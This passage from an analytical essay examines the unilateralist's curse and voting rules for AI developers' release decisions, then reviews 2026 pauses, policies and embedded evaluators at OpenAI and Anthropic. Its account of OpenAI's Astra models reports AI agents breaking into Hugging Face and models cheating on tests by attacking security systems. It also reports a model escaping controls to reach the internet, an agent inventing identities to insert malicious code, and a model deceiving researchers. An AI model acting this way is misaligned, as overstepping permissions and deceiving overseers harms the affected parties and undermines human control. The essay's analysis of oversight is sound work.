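| All five | 0.01% | 58% | 0.21 |

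Requiring even one other actor to agree prevents more than two thirds of the harmful initiatives and blocks almost no beneficial ones. A developer that can't organise a vote could still ask a rival, or an outside group with the same information, for a second opinion and hold back if they disagreed. But it would have to accept the first answer. If it kept asking until somebody agreed, it would only be meeting the requirement that one other actor agree, which is a much weaker safeguard than a majority vote.

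Averaging does slightly better than a majority vote because it takes account of how strongly each actor feels, but only if actors report honestly. When the initiative is worth −1 and one actor adds 5 to its estimate to get its way, the average is above zero half the time. If that actor instead always votes yes, the majority is wrong 12 per cent of the time. Voting is therefore probably safer among companies with money at stake.

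Requiring more yes votes makes sense if bad initiatives do much more harm than good ones do good. Suppose every actor votes correctly 84 per cent of the time whatever the stakes, and good and bad initiatives are equally common. Requiring four votes out of five is then better than requiring three if a bad initiative does at least 5.3 times as much harm as a good one does good. Requiring all five is better than requiring four only if the ratio exceeds about 150. The ratio could easily be higher than that when an initiative risks extinction, but cautious people will already demand more safety before they vote yes, so adding a strict voting rule would count the same danger twice.

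All of these figures assume independent errors, and a vote helps less when developers share the same mistakes.

### The lone veto

The top and bottom rows of the table are symmetrical. When all five actors must agree, a good initiative fails 58 per cent of the time, as often as a bad one goes ahead when any of them can act alone. Under unanimity, the most pessimistic estimate decides the outcome. An actor who blocks an initiative worth +1 believes, on average, that it is worth about −0.5.

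Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United States' 2011 veto of a United Nations resolution condemning Israeli settlements in Palestinian territory. The United States said the resolution would impede peace talks, which is a claim about the common good and not only about American interests. They accept that many vetoes reflect national interests and so are not examples of the curse. An online explainer, *The Unilateralist's Curse, An Explanation*, describes a charitable fund in which all ten managers must approve a grant. If one objects, the explainer suggests that the managers share their reasons with one another and then follow the majority.

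Giving every laboratory a veto over every release would reverse the bias instead of correcting it. Someone with a veto should also allow for the curse by asking whether the initiative would still look harmful if everyone else had good reason to approve it.

Agreements to hold back face this problem both when they are formed and afterwards. *Does the grand coalition form?* (2026), a theoretical study of binding agreements, notes that forming an agreement requires every party's signature, and that nearly all agreements between sovereign parties let any one of them withdraw. Suppose a joint slowdown would be worth +1 and needs all five developers. It begins only 42 per cent of the time. If each developer later reassesses it once, with a new, independent error, the chance that it both begins and survives is 18 per cent.

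If any four signatures were enough to start the slowdown, the chance of it starting would rise to 82 per cent. No single developer could veto it, but the fifth developer would still be free to launch, so some risk of unilateral action would remain.

### The case for mavericks

An obvious objection to the principle of conformity is that much of what people now regard as progress began with somebody who ignored the majority. Bostrom and colleagues concede that if one "backtests" the principle on history, it is "not at all clear" that universal adoption would have made things better on the whole.

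Hornbein quotes this concession in *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* and argues that lone actors have done far more good than harm. His examples are Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who reported a missile warning as a false alarm; Oskar Schindler, who saved Jewish workers from the Nazis; Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands; and Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery. He adds that loyalty to friends and the threat of lost funding, imprisonment or execution already put plenty of pressure on people to conform. He thinks a general principle of conformity would slow progress further, so those who want caution should argue from specific harms.

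Few of his examples fit the model well. The model assumes that everyone wants the common good and some people misjudge it, but Schindler and Tubman opposed people whose aims were monstrous. Petrov is known for not raising the alarm, which is closer to blocking an action alone than to taking one alone. Semmelweis fits best, since he and his critics disagreed about facts, but other doctors could easily test hand-washing and stop if it didn't work.

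Hornbein also notes that the authors shortened their discussion of history between versions. The 2013 draft said the principle might imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church and given up his work on the heliocentric theory, and called such implications "embarrassing for our argumentation". The 2016 version omits this passage. Hornbein says it also omits most of the discussion of unilateralism's importance to science. That slightly overstates the change, because the published paper keeps the concession, the main replies to it and a passage on science since the Enlightenment.

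One reply kept from the draft is that people may remember the successes better than the failures, perhaps because the successes were rarer but more extreme. Another is that earlier societies suppressed independent action so heavily that the curse partly corrected for it. A third reply, later cut from the draft, is that humanity may have been lucky, since many separate gambles on science could have amounted to one large gamble that happened to succeed.

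If people were lucky, they should adopt the principle now. If timidity was balancing the curse, removing only the curse would do harm. The draft compared this to replacing one of a pair of old moccasins with a new boot.

The five-actor model shows how large that harm could be. Suppose every actor undervalues every initiative by 1.13. If each is free to act alone, somebody carries out 95 per cent of initiatives worth +1 and 8 per cent of those worth −1, for an average gain of 0.43. A majority vote stops almost all the bad ones but approves only 40 per cent of the good ones, and the average gain falls to 0.20, less than half of what it was.

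AI developers don't seem to be that timid. Bostrom and colleagues point out that modern science rewards originality and being first, and companies also have commercial reasons to hurry. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that senior employees of several leading laboratories signed a statement in July 2026 acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

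Hornbein accepts that some fields, such as weapons technology, need particular caution, but he thinks people already understand those harms and altruists who act alone are a minor factor. A possible counterexample is from 1979, when the American magazine *The Progressive* published the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb. Only four governments were thought to know it, and all had kept it secret. The magazine's staff understood that they might help other countries build the bomb, but judged that ending the secrecy was worth that risk. Bostrom and colleagues don't claim to know whether the staff were wrong.

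In the comments on Hornbein's essay, one reader argued that the past is a poor guide because an inventor's choice used to affect mainly when a technology arrived. If one person hadn't invented the machine gun, someone else soon would have. Now, the reader argued, some inventions might determine whether humanity survives. Another reader answered that every age could have said the same. The first reader's point is stronger for irreversible steps than for technology in general, so a developer could reasonably defer to others on steps such as open-weight releases while deciding for itself about ordinary products.

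### Who gets a vote?

*The Progressive* justified publication partly by arguing that a security elite was setting nuclear policy without public scrutiny. A vote among the four governments would have gone against the magazine, but it objected to those governments being the only voters.

The same question arises with Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents that revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most of the people with clearance to read them presumably thought that a leak would do more harm than good. Ellsberg would have kept quiet if he had imagined a vote among those people, but he might have leaked the papers if he had imagined a vote that included the American public, or opponents of the war elsewhere. The principle of conformity therefore can't settle the case until somebody specifies who votes.

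A commenter on Hornbein's essay added that many of those who chose not to leak the papers had taken part in what the papers exposed. Their silence was therefore weak evidence about whether leaking served the common good. The same applies to votes by a company's employees or investors on whether to release its main product.

Bostrom and colleagues consider both wider and narrower electorates. One reason to widen the electorate is fairness. If two of the three people able to act are in favour, but almost all of the millions affected are against, it seems wrong to count only the votes of those three.

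Another problem is that the ability to act may depend on having favoured the action. Suppose twenty organisations consider building a dangerous system whose true value is −1. About three will overestimate its value enough to want to go ahead, and if only those three build it, only they can launch it. They would vote 3–0 in favour, even though a vote among all twenty would be 17–3 against. Any vote confined to frontier laboratories has this defect to some degree, because some people who think the technology too dangerous never try to build it.

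But outsiders may lack information. In the example of the airborne HIV variant, the public can't judge the danger of publication without learning what the scientists would publish. The 2013 draft suggests that the scientists imagine how outsiders who knew the secret would vote on releasing it in the actual world, where most people don't know it. A small panel with access to the secret could answer the same question with less speculation.

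### Does deference strengthen the powerful?

The draft also included an objection, dropped from the published version, that coordination can be good for a group's members and bad for everyone else. In its example, several mafia bosses have formed a cartel that any of them can destroy by leaving. The public benefits if each boss leaves as soon as it seems best to him. A norm of deferring to the group would help the bosses stay together, and they might believe they were serving the common good.

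Critics have made a similar complaint about AI companies. In September 2026, subscribers to four chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow development. According to Huamani, the plaintiffs object to "collective restraint", which they say replaces individual accountability and gives subscribers less for their money. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser, accused Anthropic and OpenAI of seeking an antitrust exemption as a pretext for a cartel.

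A group decision about safety can easily serve the group's commercial interests. *The “Safety” Cartel*, a commentary from July 2026, points out that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence whether and when a rival's model passes it. Clubic recalls that European carmakers cooperated on technology to reduce emissions and then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about a billion dollars.

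In the United States, the main legal obstacle is the Sherman Act, which restricts agreements between competitors that limit output. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that an agreement to slow AI development could count as one, and that existing exemptions give only partial protection. Other lawyers are less worried. Clubic quotes a former policy director at the Justice Department's antitrust division, who argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output and promotes competition. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

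The antitrust question is unsettled. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports one attempt to change the law, but the administration dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The subscribers' case was still before a California court in late October, when *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026) reported a dispute over arbitration. In mid-November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors, in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), whether safety cooperation needed special protection.

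The objection applies much more to some rules than to others. Companies that share evidence of danger and then decide separately give up little competition. A majority vote that binds every company to delay its products reduces competition much more, but it also does best in the model among the rules that don't need honest estimates. Giving the votes to people with no stake in the companies would reduce the danger of a cartel and help with the problem of who should have a say.

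### Independent thought and different values

A majority vote works because each voter adds some independent information. If people start to adopt the majority's beliefs as well as follow its decisions, the vote loses its value. A commenter on Hornbein's essay makes this point, advising people to "think unilaterally, act multilaterally", and illustrates it with a technique from the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock. When forecasters who don't usually agree reach the same conclusion, Tetlock becomes more confident in it than any one of them, because their agreement is unlikely to come from a shared mistake. People who fear the curse may discourage the dissent that makes such agreement informative.

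Each laboratory could write down its own assessment before seeing the others'. That would preserve disagreement better than a discussion that began with the most prestigious company's view. If the assessments were kept, people could also check later which laboratories had been right.

Deference is harder to justify when people disagree about values than when they disagree about facts. *The Unilateralist's Curse, An Explanation* describes a hypothetical case of factual disagreement in which four organisations could each deploy an AGI. They estimate the risk that it would kill everyone at 90, 10, 1 and 0.1 per cent, and only the organisation with the lowest estimate deploys. The others' estimates are evidence that it may have misjudged the risk, so it has good reason to take them into account.

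In a second version, all four agree that the risk is 0.1 per cent. Three of them refuse to accept that risk because extinction would also prevent all future generations. The fourth counts only the deaths of the roughly 7 billion people then alive. By its count, the expected toll of deployment is 7 million deaths, which better lives for everyone else could outweigh. A three-to-one vote against deployment wouldn't show that the fourth had made a factual error, so it would have less reason to change its mind.

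It might still have reason to comply, because the others would also bear the risk and deserve a say. This argument from fairness favours a vote among everyone affected, not only among the organisations able to deploy. A sensible procedure could therefore have technical experts estimate the probability of catastrophe and a body that represents the public decide how large a probability is acceptable.

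### What the rules would require of AI developers

To pool information, developers would have to show their safety evidence to one another or to a trusted third party. Holland & Knight notes that such cooperation raises trade-secret and export-control problems. Sharing evidence about progress could also intensify the race, so developers should mainly share evidence about dangers. The scheme would also need a way to detect selective reporting, since a developer that shared only its reassuring results would make the pooled estimate too optimistic.

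A designated decider should be better informed than someone chosen arbitrarily. A public agency or an independent panel that saw all five developers' evidence could in principle be as accurate as the average of their estimates, and be wrong 1.3 per cent of the time instead of 16. But it would have to see the evidence before a launch, have staff who could understand it, and resist pressure from the companies it judged. Its own biases would also affect every decision, with no second opinion to correct them.

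Deferring to existing law currently constrains a developer less than it may seem. Tam, in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, describes a California law, in force since January 2026, that makes large developers publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. These laws require disclosure and audits, but a developer could comply with all of them and still decide for itself whether to release a model, so they reduce the curse only if the disclosures change somebody's mind.

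A real vote would need rules about who votes. If only the leading American laboratories do, developers elsewhere have little reason to accept the result. The Chinese state newspaper China Daily, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, mocked the proposed slowdown as a club that had written its membership rules before announcing the guest list. Voters would also need enough information to judge. Holland & Knight describes a proposal to place independent evaluators inside companies, with "employee-like" access to their systems and training. These evaluators could brief the voters, or cast votes themselves, without passing trade secrets to competitors.

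The imagined vote needs no institution and no access, so any developer could adopt it today. But nobody else could check that the developer had done so honestly, and the developer would have to predict how rivals would judge a system they had never tested. Published release criteria would make this prediction easier, because each developer could apply the others' criteria to its own model.

All these rules work less well if anyone refuses to follow them. Suppose four of five developers obey a vote among themselves that needs three in favour, while the fifth decides alone. An initiative worth −1 then goes ahead 17 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent if all five obey a majority vote. This is about as good as making the fifth developer the designated decider. With two holdouts and a majority vote among the other three, the figure is 34 per cent. If each developer obeys only the votes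 it agrees with, the figure returns to 58 per cent.

Bostrom and colleagues discuss a similar case where four nations agree to vote on a geoengineering project and a fifth wants to vote but intends to go ahead whatever the result. They suggest that excluding the fifth might be fair, since it won't make the sacrifice the others make, and might encourage nations to comply. But exclusion is a small penalty for a party that never meant to obey the result. *Does the grand coalition form?* identifies ways to hold a reluctant party to an agreement, such as a supranational court or a contract backed by collateral. Within one country, a government could enforce the agreement by fining a developer or prohibiting the release. No international court has that authority over AI, and a developer outvoted in one country might find another willing to let it proceed.

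## What have AI developers done and promised?

No international court can stop a determined AI developer, so restraint still depends largely on each developer's own judgement. Between July and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each delayed training a model, and OpenAI cancelled a release. Both companies decided for themselves when to stop and restart. They also made promises that give outsiders more influence, but few would let anyone overrule the companies.

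### Publishing the weights

Open-weight release comes closest to the situation that Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg described, because any developer with a comparable model can do it and nobody can undo it. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but published only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full one for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

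OpenAI could withhold its own model, but it couldn't stop others from training a similar one. In June 2019 Connor Leahy, then a student in Munich, announced that he had made his own version and would publish it. After talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere, he decided not to. He still didn't think the model was dangerous, but he didn't want to undermine a habit of caution that might matter for later models. In August two recent graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own version of the full model, more than two months before OpenAI released the original. They reasoned that many others could do the same, and that a public model would help people detect machine-written text.

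Leahy followed Bostrom and colleagues' recommended rule of deferring in action even while disagreeing. His restraint made little difference because another group that could publish decided to do so. This isn't a clear case of the curse, which requires the action to be harmful, because OpenAI itself had found little harm by the end of the year.

A laboratory that withholds a dangerous capability gives people only limited time to prepare for it. If the best open-weight models stay less than a year behind the best closed ones, a similar capability will be available within a year in a model that nobody can withdraw.

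A developer that waits also loses some of its lead. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that the delay had probably lost it "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary on the company. Companies that publish open weights had no obligation to wait with Anthropic.

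### OpenAI and Astra

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cyberattack tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In response, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research systems, then gradually restored these abilities under tighter controls. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release.

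OpenAI disclosed the training pause on 18 August, apparently after it had ended, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company said that its largest planned training run was still on hold and that the new security requirements had brought "great cost and delays". It estimated that monitoring its models took about a fifth as much computing power as the monitored activity. Outsiders had no way to check when the pause began or how much work it covered.

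Meanwhile, OpenAI had become worried about an unreleased model called Astra. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for dangerous capabilities, it then had to slow Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. A model is critical in this sense if it can do either of the following:

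- find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help
- plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal.

In *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026), OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to meet the threshold. In one test, Astra found unknown flaws in a web browser and combined them to take control of the computer running it. OpenAI also concluded that its safeguards were now good enough for release. It planned to offer Astra widely but limit the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers at first. It had restarted the large training run on 28 August.

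OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran most of the tests it reported, judged the safeguards and chose the launch date. Some of its evidence was encouraging. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in jailbreak tests, which try to trick a model into giving forbidden help, compared with 59 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, OpenAI gave the models extremely hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this 56 per cent of the time and Astra never did.

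These results show that Astra was safer than its predecessor under OpenAI's test conditions, but not that it was safe enough. If Astra's failures to refuse were independent, someone who tried eight different jailbreaks would get past its refusals at least once about half the time. Real failures tend to be related, though, and OpenAI had further safeguards behind the refusals, including automated classifiers and closer monitoring of risky accounts. The case for release therefore depended on how well all these safeguards worked together against attackers OpenAI hadn't anticipated, which is hard to estimate before launch.

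Outside tests give some reason to want more than a developer's own assurance. Britain's AI Security Institute found that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic took real actions without permission in 10 of 122 test runs, according to UA.News' *OpenAI cancels October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests*. One agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to persuade its maintainer. The institute noted that some tasks were difficult or impossible to complete as set, which may have encouraged such behaviour.

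OpenAI released Astra in early September as GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic released its own new model, Claude Opus 5.5, on 22 September.

Later that month OpenAI stopped again, pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models after a model inside the company got around security controls and gained unauthorised internet access (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). OpenAI later said the pause had a "real competitive cost".

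OpenAI then cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the model had ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, confirmed that the model had not met the company's requirements for staying within a task, getting permission and reporting to users. A month earlier, OpenAI had called the original Astra its most aligned model to date, partly because it was better at staying within its authorised scope, but that improvement evidently didn't carry over reliably to the next version.

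The cancellation is the clearest case in 2026 of a developer finding a fault and withholding a nearly finished product. But it delayed OpenAI by only weeks. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, about seven weeks after news of the cancellation and eight days after Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. The Geek's *OpenAI выпустила GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), a Russian report on the launch, reports that OpenAI charged programmers 20 per cent less for it than for GPT-6 Astra.

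A developer that tests one version after another and releases the first to pass has several chances to be wrongly reassured. It may also have fixed real faults between versions. Outsiders who see only the final pass can't tell how much repeated testing and real fixes each contributed to it.

### Anthropic's delayed training run

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. The company moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and said it would wait longer if its safety work wasn't ready. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

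Anthropic used the time to move dozens of technical staff from improving capabilities to safety and security, with more than 100 others to follow. It also fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems and began training sensitive models on isolated computers to make their weights harder to steal. But smaller research projects continued during the delay, and Amodei acknowledged that they would make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

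Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait after training any model that advances the frontier. During that time, it may use the model for safety research but not for research aimed at making future models more capable. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves.

The wait probably slows Anthropic only a little. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). If AI doubles the company's speed, giving up all AI help for 14 days would set it back about 7 days. It can still use older models, so the actual delay is shorter. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which by the same calculation would set Anthropic back at most 30 to 45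 days per model.

Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see training begin, so outsiders cannot verify the delay. It still believes that Anthropic moved something, because the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in a 26 October filing to investors, and false statements in such a filing carry legal risk. Its more serious complaint is that Anthropic alone decides when the safety work is good enough. Anthropic also decides which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the 14-day wait.

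Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models, although the company had updated its best existing models three weeks earlier. OpenAI responded on the day of Amodei's announcement with its own essay on limiting superintelligence, but not with a matching delay in training.

### Error, rivalry or self-interest?

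None of these cases proves that the unilateralist's curse has operated among AI developers. Proof would require knowing how several developers estimated the value of the same step before one of them took it, and the step's actual value. Developers rarely publish such estimates. Their models also differ, so Anthropic's decision not to launch one system isn't necessarily a judgement against OpenAI's launch of another.

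AI developers know little about one another's judgements. OpenAI says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). It therefore can't easily treat their restraint as evidence, although under the theory it should.

Commercial motives could explain both launches and delays. OpenAI and Anthropic lose sales when they wait, which gives them a reason to release early. But a serious accident could drive away customers and lead to lawsuits and new regulation, so even a company that cares only about profit has reasons to be cautious. In November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

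Anthropic announced its training delay eleven days after its shares began trading. The shares rose about 7 per cent that morning, but Tech Trenches doesn't credit the whole rise to the announcement, because index funds also had to buy them that day. The price still suggests that investors weren't greatly worried by six weeks without a training run. Restraint that costs a company little is only weak evidence of how it would behave if the cost were high.

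A launch that causes no disaster may still have been unwise. If each release of a dangerous model carried a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, ten releases would all go well about 60 per cent of the time. The public also doesn't learn of every mistake promptly. An OpenAI agent entered an Australian government health-statistics system in June 2026, and the authorities complained that the company took almost three months to tell them.

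In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that the risk of disaster from developing AI depends on how carefully people build it, and so isn't fixed like the odds of a dice roll. If he is right, the same kind of launch can be a good idea for one company and a bad one for another. The basic model of the unilateralist's curse assumes instead that a launch is equally good or bad whoever carries it out.

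He also denies that Anthropic's strategy is to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. He says the company aims for a "race to the top", in which good safety practices attract staff and customers and rivals then copy them. But he admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz emphasises that admission in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, arguing that Anthropic prompts others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how good Anthropic's safety practices are, and Mowshowitz considers them badly inadequate.

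### Promises to stop

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any other project that shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI first. It said a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

OpenAI judges for itself whether a rival is close enough and trustworthy enough to trigger this "stop and assist" clause, so the clause can't stop OpenAI if it thinks the conditions haven't been met. The clause deals more directly with racing than with misjudgement. If OpenAI kept the promise, there would be one fewer competitor, but the leading project would still decide alone whether its AGI was safe. In its August and September accounts of slowing down, OpenAI relied on the Preparedness Framework and didn't mention the clause.

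The Preparedness Framework has had more visible effects, because it led OpenAI to slow Astra's development before the company was certain the model was dangerous. A written threshold makes a worrying result harder to explain away under pressure to launch. But OpenAI interprets the threshold and can rewrite it. In August it said it planned to revise the framework to cover training as well as release. That could make the framework stricter, but nobody outside the company would have to approve the change.

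Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions committed the company to pausing if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that unconditional commitment, and Anthropic now makes no promise to stop when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. The company argued that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones determine how fast AI development proceeds. It had always kept the right to revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop important commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones.

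The argument is reasonable as a response to competition, but the change weakens a protection against Anthropic's own mistakes. An unconditional rule would bind the company even when it had convinced itself that it should continue. Under the new policy, it has to judge both how dangerous its model is and how close its rivals are, and it has commercial reasons to conclude that they are close.

Anthropic was still willing to delay after dropping the promise, as the postponed training run shows. But Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei describes the November measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, so Anthropic remains free to end them. An earlier Anthropic pledge, which Tech Trenches criticised in June, would have applied only if every rival slowed down too, which means any one rival could have prevented it from taking effect.

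Amodei also says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. That promise offers no protection if the company wrongly believes it can. Mowshowitz asks why Amodei is confident that he would find out about such a mistake and then stop.

### Evaluators inside the companies

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess training as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step alone, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match it.

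Anthropic began in October with a team from METR. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. The table compares one team at each company, based on UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

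| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Company laptops, office space and tools roughly like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Models in training, testing and internal use, within agreed limits |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Evaluators must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with staff it hasn't approved in advance |
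| Publication | No prior approval, but Anthropic can request limited redactions, which METR may publicly dispute | Public reports, with a right to explain the limits on the work |

Several researchers say OpenAI's arrangement falls short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told the station that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but agrees that OpenAI hasn't kept the pledge. He later added that Anthropic hadn't fully provided employee-like access either, partly because both companies have trade secrets to protect.

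Neither company's announced arrangements give evaluators a veto. The evaluators provide a second opinion, which could greatly reduce harmful launches if developers agreed to act on it, but a developer that disagrees can still launch. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra the day after it announced the programme, when the four-month study had barely begun and couldn't have informed the decision, although some of the evaluators had worked with OpenAI before.

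The evaluators' main power is that they can publish what they find. METR's finding about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research gave outsiders evidence that they would otherwise have had to get from the company. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or competitors. Evaluators can see such material and publish their conclusions without revealing it.

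METR now works inside both companies. It could notice when one company considers something dangerous that the other considers acceptable, even if it can't pass details between them. But the more both companies rely on METR, the more likely they are to share its mistakes.

### The letter, the accord and the law

The "Pacing the Frontier" letter calls for the ability to slow AI development. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, counted 1,224 signatures from employees of frontier laboratories, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The letter can't stop any developer, but it does suggest that many people who build these systems worry about the pace of development. That fits an industry caught in a race at least as well as one led by its most optimistic members. However, alarmed employees were more likely to sign, so the signatures don't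 show what the average employee thinks.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. They pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, so a signatory that disagrees with an evaluator can still launch. It has had some effect, since OpenAI presents its new assessments partly as a way to meet the commitment. Critics suspect OpenAI prefers to cite the accord over Altman's earlier promise because the accord requires less.

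A company could also publish a model's weights without breaking its pledge to work with evaluators, and an evaluator who objected afterwards would be too late to stop it.

Illinois's compulsory annual audits, due to begin in 2028, may expose a developer that ignores its own rules, but they can't stop it from releasing a model. A developer can also train and release several models between audits.

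The federal government has already shown that it can override a company. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, citing national security without specifying its concerns, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The order could restrain a developer that disagreed, but without published reasons, outsiders could not judge whether the government had overestimated the danger.

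Amodei now wants Congress to create a more regular form of control. His proposed law would make frontier companies assess risks whenever they begin to train a new frontier model or use one internally, as well as before release. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and regulators could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable. An expert agency would set capability levels that no company could pass without matching improvements in safety. He argues that voluntary measures aren't enough, because a single company that refuses them could endanger the public.

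That is the main weakness of every voluntary rule of deference, and a regulator with the power to block would address it. But the plan was still a proposal in December 2026, and it would exempt smaller companies, so a small developer that published the weights of a fairly capable model might escape it. Mowshowitz doubts that risk reports would restrain a company determined to treat them as paperwork. He notes that Anthropic itself wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy separate.

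OpenAI proposed a different limit on the day Amodei published his plan. It wants developers to agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, and to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each successive threshold. It suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely next words, so lower is better.

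OpenAI has decided to publish its perplexity figures over time, even though they are commercially sensitive. If others did the same, each developer would guess less about its rivals. But a leading developer could also learn from the figures that a competitor is close behind, and in some race models this makes the leader take fewer precautions. The proposal does not bind anyone so far, and OpenAI says the details still need work.

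Neither company's plan would restrain a developer in a country that didn't adopt it. Amodei favours coordination with China but calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. In September he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if used well.

Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, disagrees about how much time is needed. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused and seemed determined to race, he would want American developers to resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead.
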